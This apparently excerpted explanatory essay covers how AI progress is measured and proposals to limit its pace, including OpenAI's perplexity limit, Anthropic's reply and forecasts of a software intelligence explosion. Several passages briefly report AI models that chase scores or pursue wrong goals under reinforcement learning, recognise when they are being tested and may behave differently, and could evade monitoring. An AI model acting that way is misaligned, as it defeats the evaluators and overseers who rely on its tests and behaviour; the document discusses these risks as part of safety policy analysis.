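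*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that a model's time horizon is roughly proportional to e^(3.69C), where C is its capability on the index. If capability rises by a steady 0.55 units a year, the horizon therefore grows more than sevenfold a year. Progress looks like a straight line on a chart of the index and a steepening curve on a chart of the horizon, although both largely describe the same models getting better at the same kinds of task.

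Treating hours as the true unit of capability leads to odd conclusions. METR estimated a time horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6. Measured in hours, that one update was a larger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Percentages can also mislead. On the Remote Labor Index, a rise from 21 to 41.3 per cent is slightly larger than one from 2.5 to 21 per cent in percentage points, but less than half as large in log-odds.

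The same doubt applies to the apparent acceleration in 2024. More than half of the benchmarks in the Rosetta study date from 2024 or later, and many of them test the mathematics, programming and multi-step work where reasoning models excel. If these tests have steeper slopes than the fit assigns them, capability will seem to jump when they enter the data, just as model C jumped from 3 to 4 when the slope was wrong. METR's researchers also found faster growth from 2024, by a factor of about 1.75, but their task set, too, joins very short tasks to much longer ones. The agreement between the two measures is therefore weaker evidence of a real acceleration than it appears.

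The best reply is that many useful questions require only ranking models by capability. For example, algorithmic progress can be measured by comparing the training compute of an old and a new model of equal capability, and relabeling the scale doesn't change whether they are equal. The Rosetta study's direct comparisons, which give a median of tenfold a year, depend on little else. Its main estimate of sixfold depends more on the choice of scale, because it assumes that capability rises linearly with the logarithm of compute.

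A scale can also be useful by predicting something new. The Rosetta index explained 85 per cent of the variation in METR's time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), compared with a median of 62 per cent for single benchmarks. People also care about hours of work and finished projects, whether or not these are units of capability. A claim that progress has sped up still depends on the unit, but it is more convincing if the change shows up in compute, hours and completed projects.

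### Which measures can isolate general methods?

The index, the time horizon and the Remote Labor Index all score finished systems, so they cannot distinguish the effect of a better general method from that of fine-tuning, reasoning training or a better scaffold. In principle, evaluators could score each model on the index before and after post-training. But a model fresh from pretraining does badly on most such tasks, as METR found with GPT-4, so its score would be a poor measure of pretraining quality.

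The pattern of scores gives a partial clue to specialisation, which leaves some results well above the fit and others below, as with Claude on programming and photographs. Loss on a fixed text comes closer to isolating the effect of pretraining, but it still doesn't separate better architectures from better data.

In *AI Architecture*, the economist Robin Hanson proposes tracking the architectures themselves. Researchers would assign a prior probability to every possible architecture, without using knowledge of what works, and then record how improbable each notable new system was. This could be expressed in bits, so that an architecture with a prior probability of one in a million would count as about 20 bits. The record might show whether inventions arrive steadily or in rare large jumps, and Hanson hopes it would help forecast them.

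Hanson suggests doing the same for parameter settings. A commenter objected that this can't work for a network's weights, because training the same network twice produces very different values. Even for architectures, the numbers would depend on how researchers describe the space of designs, and an improbable design may be useless. The measure would separate architecture from fine-tuning by construction, but it would miss general improvements that don't change the architecture, such as the Chinchilla rule.

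## Which measures have been proposed for limiting the pace of AI?

A government that wants to slow AI, or to regulate only the most capable models, needs a measurable quantity and a threshold at which its rules apply. Training compute was the obvious choice because officials can estimate it in advance from the number of chips and the length of the training run. In late 2026, the leading laboratories began discussing two alternatives: limits on how well a model predicts text and limits on what the finished system can do.

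### Compute thresholds

California's SB 53, a safety law for developers of the largest models, covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic supported the law, but since June 2026 it has recommended lowering the threshold to 10^25 FLOP. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, justified the change by saying that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributed many recent gains to better algorithms.

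David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP could burden smaller developers. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he put the leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the threshold. His estimate is hard to reconcile with McCandlish's account, unless other laboratories use far more compute than Anthropic. But McCandlish said only "most" models, and a commenter on the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's largest ones could still exceed 10^26 FLOP.

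Some proposed international agreements would ban AI training above a set amount of compute. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, under which states would also move AI chips into monitored data centres and restrict research that would weaken the limit. Forethought gives the proposed maximum as 10^24 FLOP. The plan focuses on training because a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run.

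### How better methods erode a threshold

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor g each year, then after t years a capability that once took C₀ takes

C(t) = C₀ / g^t

Barnett cites estimates of g from 3 to 60. The table starts from a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP. Its last column assumes a single chip that performs 10^14 useful operations a second, or about 3 × 10^21 a year.

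| Yearly gain | Compute needed after four years (FLOP) | Time until one chip could do the training in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.2 × 10^23 | 7.3 years |
| 10× | 10^21 | 3.5 years |
| 60× | 7.7 × 10^17 | 2.0 years |

Barnett explains that this causes two problems. The legal limit has to keep coming down, and clusters too small to monitor eventually become able to train a dangerous model. If one consumer chip were enough to train one, limits on compute would probably be unworkable.

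The 60-fold rate is a poor guide to what would happen under a ban. It comes from Scher's study of how quickly developers caught up with existing models, which some did by training on a stronger model's outputs. An effective ban would stop the supply of ever stronger models to copy, though developers could still copy those that already exist.

Even the threefold rate may be too high, because a ban would also stop the gains that past methods got from ever larger training runs. An early version of Gundlach and colleagues' study, which Forethought uses, gives doubling times of seven months when compute grows and thirteen months when it is fixed at 10^18 FLOP. Over four years, efficiency would rise about 116 times in the first case and about 13 times in the second. A capability that took 10^25 FLOP would then need about 9 × 10^22 or 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Forethought concludes that a fixed limit would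 last longer than its proponents expected, and that there is less need to restrict research as well.

The same argument counts against plans that let compute grow while limiting algorithmic progress. One such plan, AI 2040, would allow the largest training runs to grow from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 by 2035. Forethought thinks that larger runs would make good methods easy to notice. If nobody had yet invented the transformer, even a badly built one might beat an LSTM by a factor of 100 at today's scale.

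However, this evidence all concerns text prediction. Reasoning training raised scores on many tests with little extra training compute, and nobody has shown that such gains would stop if compute stopped growing. McCandlish's figures add to the doubt. backslashN worries that if frontier models already take less than 10^26 FLOP to train, clusters not monitored under any agreement may soon be large enough to matter.

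### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise as safety techniques and human capabilities improved. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the statement containing the proposal, says that a developer should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. For the first limit, Altman and Brockman would focus on whether people can still monitor what the models are doing. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), the statement came a few hours after an essay on the same subject by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

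Their preferred measure is perplexity, which shows how poorly a model predicts text, used alongside other evaluations. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had argued for it earlier that month in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pachocki argues that new and unexpected abilities mostly come from better pretraining, while prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning draw them out. Benchmarks stop being useful within a few years, but OpenAI has tracked perplexity since its early models. Pachocki also thinks that AI could produce many new pretraining methods in a short time, as soon as 2027, and wants a measure that would detect these advances whether people or AI invented them.

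A limit on perplexity has a clear advantage over a limit on compute because it also restrains progress from better pretraining methods. Under the scaling law, loss depends on effective compute, so if pretraining methods become three times as efficient, a developer at the perplexity limit can use only a third as much compute. Under a limit on compute, the developer could use the better methods to reach a lower loss.

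Evaluators run the pretrained model, before any reasoning training, on text it has not seen and calculate the loss, which OpenAI reports as log-perplexity. On OpenAI's own code, this loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the newest models. Pachocki reports that groundbreaking results in mathematics began with a model with a loss of about 0.76. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

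Most of the recent fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss happened quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the company's figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. OpenAI attributes this mostly to long-term investment in research and compute, and in smaller part to automation. The published losses alone aren't enough to work out how much came from better methods, because that would also require the compute used for each model.

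### What a fair comparison would need

Laboratories would first have to test their models on the same text. Code is more predictable than ordinary prose, so a loss of 0.8 on one company's code cannot be compared with a rival model's loss on news articles. OpenAI acknowledges that code is also a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what they were trained on. Evaluators would also have to give every model the same amount of preceding text, since more context makes the next word easier to predict.

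The test text must also be absent from the training data, and a public test set would soon leak into it. A private one avoids this, but a test set of OpenAI's code, for example, would hardly be neutral, because OpenAI's own models may have learned from similar code. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a reasonable third party could fairly easily build a shared test set.

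Comparisons of loss per token need to correct for differences in tokenization. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-character passage equally well, each with a total loss of 225. If one splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 0.90 and about 1.13. Dividing by characters instead gives 0.225 for both. This may matter for OpenAI's graph, because the company changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reports concern that the figures don't allow for the change, and says that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Thezvi doubts this but considers it possible.

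Even with a perfect comparison, equal reductions in loss wouldn't correspond to equal increases in effective compute or ability. No model can get below the irreducible loss E, and nobody knows its value for OpenAI's code. With a scaling exponent of 0.154, reducing loss from 0.76 to 0.70 takes 5.5 times as much effective compute if E is 0.50, and about 170 times as much if E is 0.65. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in perplexity to bring larger gains in ability as models approach the irreducible loss. If so, each successive limit on an evenly spaced scale would allow a larger gain in ability.

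### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, led the 2020 study behind the scaling rule that the Chinchilla rule replaced. On 4 December, he published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) and offered to collaborate on shared measures. He calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

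One objection to the proposed measure is that it misses much of what makes models capable. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
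| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Between GPT-4o and o3, the score rose by 22 points with almost no change in loss. Epoch AI found that the frontier advanced 14 points a year on its own index, so this gain is about a year and a half of frontier progress. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

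Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity doesn't measure reasoning, so these figures mainly show how much it misses. They also come from the period between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when OpenAI's pretraining loss changed little, as thezvi notes. The loss then fell sharply in 2026, when the breakthroughs in mathematics arrived. Perplexity may be a better guide to progress that year than in the previous two, but the timing alone can't separate the effect of better pretraining from that of other changes.

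Kaplan's second objection is that developers could game the measure. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never uses the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it would give zero probability to any token containing one. Since −ln 0 is infinite, a single Z in the test would make the model's perplexity infinite, and it would comply with any limit. Auditors would catch this trick, perhaps by reading the training code or briefly retraining the model to recover hidden abilities. A company that switched its models from predicting the next token to predicting several at once would be harder to judge, because the change might be a good-faith improvement.

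The third objection is that a limit covering only pretraining would lead laboratories to put more effort into reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. Kaplan also cites Anthropic's automated measure of misaligned behaviour, on which the small Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19 and the much larger Fable 5.2 scored lower, at 2.67. This would suggest that limiting pretraining reduces safety, but Kaplan warns that larger models are also better at recognising when someone is testing them.

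A limit on loss would let laboratories keep improving their pretraining methods without using them in a large run. Larsen and colleagues call this an overhang. If methods improved threefold each year, a two-year freeze would leave a ninefold improvement available to anyone who broke the agreement or stole the methods. Larsen and colleagues would therefore restrict pretraining research too. They still favour OpenAI's proposal as it stands, because a delay is valuable even if some catching up follows, and because companies could amend a flawed standard later.

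### Limiting what the finished system can do

Kaplan prefers to combine several measures, including capability indices measured after all training is complete and direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports that Amodei likewise prefers capability thresholds to limits on compute. Amodei also proposes that companies wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve its successors.

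The choice of measure determines which kinds of progress a limit would restrain.

| Limit on | Better pretraining methods and data | Fine-tuning and reasoning training | Tools and scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Not restrained | Restrained only by the compute they use | Not restrained |
| Pretraining loss | Restrained | Largely not restrained | Not restrained |
| Capability index | Restrained | Restrained | Restrained if the tests include them |

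A capability index, unlike perplexity, mixes gains from pretraining with gains from everything added later. This mixing is a serious fault in a measure of algorithmic progress but a minor one in a safety limit, because a dangerous ability is just as dangerous whether it comes from pretraining or from a scaffold.

Capability thresholds are generally harder to apply in practice than perplexity thresholds. A developer can track loss during pretraining and stop when it reaches the limit, but can measure capability only after the model exists. The capability score also depends on how hard the evaluators tried to bring out the model's abilities. Tests also saturate, and a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

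Few replies have followed Kaplan's. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, argues that AI's share of the work of building models, and whether people are getting better at monitoring AI, deserve at least as much attention as model performance. None of these limits has an agreed number. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki did not propose a first limit or a date, and Amodei would leave the thresholds to the authorities.

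## What does the distinction change in forecasts of AI progress?

A forecaster who extends a single trend line assumes that everything causing the trend will continue as before. Two of the causes may soon change. Spending on compute can't keep multiplying every year, so its growth will probably slow. AI may also take over the research that improves methods, and the methods could then improve faster. A forecaster who knows only the combined rate of progress can't work out the effect of either change.

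### If compute grows more slowly

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, split the growth of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, between training compute and software. Software here includes post-training. In yearly growth rates, their equation is

g_horizon = γ × (g_compute + g_software)

Each g is the natural logarithm of a yearly growth factor, so g is 0.69 for something that doubles every year. γ measures how compute affects the horizon when methods stay the same. Whitfill and colleagues measured it at 0.454 by comparing models of different sizes within Meta's Llama 3.1 family and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. At that value, ten times the compute multiplies the horizon by about 2.8.

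That leaves g_software as the only unknown. It comes to 1.27, or a 3.5-fold gain a year, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 2-fold to 37-fold. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, software accounts for 46 per cent of the horizon's growth.

We can't predict the effect of a slowdown in compute from this split alone, because researchers also need compute to test new methods. Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute for experiments is the only limit on the search for better methods. In their model, software grows in proportion to that compute, and halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the horizon. The table compares this with the opposite extreme, in which software keeps improving by a factor of 3.5 a year whatever happens to compute.

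| Growth of compute | Horizon's doubling time if software improves regardless | Horizon's doubling time if software depends on compute |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5× a year | 7 months | 7 months |
| 2.1× a year (half the growth rate) | 9 months | 13 months |
| None | 14 months | Growth fades towards zero |

The truth probably lies between the two columns. When Whitfill and colleagues also included the contribution of researchers' labour, and assumed that labour kept growing, halving compute growth slowed the horizon's growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50.

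They then applied the model to OpenAI's spending forecasts, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. In this forecast, an AI system that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 per cent reliability, the same milestone comes seven years later than on the simple trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress they require happens after the slowdown.

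The dates are outdated because they extend a trend in which the horizon doubled every seven months, and it has grown much faster than that since 2023. The reasoning about delays still holds if software depends on compute as strongly as the model assumes, but the model also assumes that AI researchers could not keep improving software with a fixed supply of chips. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, predicted only that limits on compute would slow the trend somewhat. It described substantial automation of AI research as likely once horizons reached tens of hours. METR put Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more in spring 2026.

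### When AI does the research

A software intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration in AI progress without any growth in compute or human labour. Better software increases the number or ability of AI systems that do research, these systems improve the software further, and each round takes less time than the last. Improvements get harder to find, which could prevent this acceleration.

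Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate these opposing forces with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, and progress keeps slowing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half. If each later doubling also takes 50 per cent more papers than the one before, the doublings come ever faster, and efficiency becomes infinite eight months after the start. In reality, physical limits would stop this growth, though nobody knows how soon.

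Eth and Davidson summarise the contest in one number, r, the returns to software research. It is the number of times software doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Once AI does all the research on fixed hardware, each doubling takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. At r = 1 the doubling time is constant. At r = 0.7 each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, and at r = 3 it takes 37 per cent less time. A value below 1 wouldn't necessarily mean slow progress. If the first doubling took a month and r were 0.7, software would still improve about 30-fold in the first year.

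Researchers can estimate r from historical data by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort. Eth and Davidson collected central estimates of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for computer vision and 3.5 for SAT solvers. The vision estimate is the most relevant of these, but it ranges from 0.8 to 2.4, so the true value could be above or below 1.

Their own best guess for AI as a whole is higher, at about 1 to 4. They reason that fine-tuning, scaffolding and running models faster multiply the gains from better training, which might as much as double r, and that new capabilities might double it again. Whether r is above 1 can therefore depend on whether a forecaster counts only general training methods or also counts everything added afterwards. Both factors are judgements rather than measurements, and the first seems high because gains from prompts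 and scaffolds often overlap.

### Two conditions instead of one

With a single r, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's October 2026 model therefore divides AI progress into capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is the output per unit of compute on those tasks, counting the compute used to run the AI researchers but not to train them.

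An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever more cheaply while the tasks that still need people hold everything up. If only capability improves, the same chips support the same amount of AI labour, now spread over more tasks. Each kind of progress has its own returns, and both have to exceed 1:

efficiency returns = g_eff / g_res

capability returns = (k × s × g_horizon) / ((1 − σ) × g_res)

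The growth rates are again logarithms, and the central values are as follows:

- g_eff = 0.92 is the yearly gain in efficiency, about 2.5-fold.
- g_res = 0.86 is the growth of research staff at leading laboratories, about 2.4-fold a year.
- g_horizon = 1.93 is the growth of METR's time horizon since 2023, about sevenfold a year.
- s = 0.46 is software's share of that growth, from Whitfill and colleagues.
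- k = 1.31 describes how quickly research work thins out as tasks get longer. At this value, each doubling of the horizon automates 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before.
- σ = 0.61 measures how far more output on one task can make up for less on another.

Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of these inputs from ranges meant to span the published evidence.

| Returns | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
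|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

An explosion therefore follows in 49 per cent of the simulations. Tadepalli warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on how wide a range is assumed for each input. Efficiency is the tighter constraint in 80 per cent of simulations, and this finding is somewhat more robust.

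The capability estimate of 3.45 is uncertain. The value of k comes from only 15 METR tasks that took people more than four hours. Fitting k to all 27 tasks that took over an hour gives 0.52, which would cut the capability returns to about 1.4. Tadepalli also assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and no longer ones. But deciding which experiment to run next may take an experienced researcher ten minutes, and models are still poor at it.

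The rate of efficiency progress matters most to whether an explosion occurs. Learning its true value would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24 per cent. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress ends in an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth. Putting different published rates into Tadepalli's formula shows why.

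| Yearly efficiency gain | Where it comes from | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1× | Gundlach and colleagues, counting only gains that don't depend on scale | 0.1 |
| 2.5× | Tadepalli's weighted average of four estimates | 1.07 |
| 3.2× | Fall in the cost of running open models at a fixed science score | 1.4 |
| 10× | Epoch AI's informal guess for all training | 2.7 |

The rates in the top and bottom rows are for training. Only the 3.2-fold fall measures the cost of running a model, which the formula requires. That figure is based on a small set of open models, and if Byrnes is right about distillation, the fall in running costs would also slow once training compute stopped growing.

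### Scale-dependent gains cut both ways

An Epoch AI essay notes that many estimates of r assume software progress of threefold a year, a rate its author now considers too low. Using tenfold instead would roughly double r, because r is a ratio of growth rates and the logarithm of 10 is about twice that of 3. But the essay also argues that the models behind these estimates ignore training compute as a source of software progress. If much of the measured gain came from running a few old inventions at ever larger scale, forecasters have credited researchers with progress that would stop if the supply of chips stopped growing.

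Counting only scale-independent gains, as in the 1.1-fold row, on the other hand understates algorithmic progress. The transformer had to be invented, and it would have improved on the LSTM even if compute had never grown again. If an invention whose advantage grew as steeply with scale were discovered today, it would immediately bring a larger gain, because today's clusters are far larger than those of 2017. Scale dependence therefore makes the next major invention more valuable, but implies that its value would stop growing if hardware stayed fixed.

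It could also make such inventions harder to find. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". If a method instead looked bad at small scale but good at large scale, researchers could easily discard it after a small test. Eth and Davidson answer that more efficient software reduces the compute needed for every experiment, and that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But those predictions extended a known training recipe, which is easier than ranking new ones.

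Better data might avoid the problem. AI researchers could perhaps build better practice tasks for reinforcement learning without ever larger training runs, although nobody knows how much this would help. Epoch AI's author now thinks an explosion is less likely than before but doesn't rule one out. He or she puts the chance of something as extreme as a 100,000-fold software gain in a year at about 15 per cent.

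### The compute that the model leaves out

Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute used in training and experiments, and this omission could determine the result. If experiment compute counts as a research input, research effort has been growing at 1.15 a year instead of 0.86, and the efficiency returns fall from 1.07 to 0.80. Tadepalli includes this faster growth at the edge of the simulated range, but in the simulations, a shortage of chips for experiments never slows an explosion.

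How much that matters depends on whether clever researchers can make do with fewer experiments. Whitfill and Wu, whom Tadepalli cites, reached opposite answers using two definitions of compute. They found that labour could readily replace compute when they counted all research compute, but not at all when they counted the number of frontier-sized experiments it could support.

Other simplifications make an explosion look less likely. In the model, people always keep some of the tasks, so it can't describe fully automated research. An AI with better judgement than any human about which ideas to pursue would also be counted as more efficient at only that task, though its choices might improve everything else.

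### What laboratories say about their own research

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began publishing figures on how much AI speeds up their work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI, but Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

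OpenAI measured activity in its research organisation. By mid-August, its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour there, whereas before June they had worked less than people did. Experiments per researcher also reached a record, but OpenAI's compute had grown too. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

None of these figures measures either of Tadepalli's rates. A company can increase its agent-workdays just by giving agents more chips, and the share of code that AI writes differs from the share of research tasks it can do. Anthropic has come closer to measuring capability by sorting its model research into 378 kinds of task and rating how far AI has automated each, but it published only the totals, so Tadepalli couldn't use them.

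One of Anthropic's tests looks more like a measure of efficiency. Each new Claude model has to speed up the same small training program without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. This is strong evidence that Claude has become better at a real research task, but it doesn't mean that Anthropic's own training became 52 times cheaper. Engineers have already heavily optimised Anthropic's own training code, and the test measures running time on a small model.

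Capability indices come closer to measuring a rate of progress, but their trends are sensitive to the chosen starting point. According to *Over eight months of progress in two*, Anthropic's index rose 1.86 times as fast after Claude Opus 4.5 as before it, or 4.28 times as fast if the comparison starts at Opus 4.6, just two months before Mythos Preview. Acceleration also doesn't by itself show that AI is doing the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

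METR's assessment inside Anthropic is the best attempt to separate the causes. It found that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, though according to the website Globaia, METR wouldn't be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up by October, mainly by assisting researchers, and ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. But compute was still growing, so the doubled pace doesn't show that progress would sustain itself without more chips.

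*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses such reports for a rough test of whether AI progress will become self-sustaining. Under its calibration, this happens if each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Engineers' reported gains since coding agents appeared imply about 9 per cent per point. Over 14 points, about a year's progress at the recent rate, that compounds to a 3.3-fold productivity gain, short of the sevenfold gain required. The true figure is below 9 per cent if engineers overestimate how much AI helps them, though the paper also finds that the figure has been rising.

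Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that there was a more than 60 per cent chance that a model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028. Even that wouldn't guarantee explosive progress. If each improvement were more than twice as hard to find as the last, fully automated research on a fixed stock of chips would start fast and then slow down.
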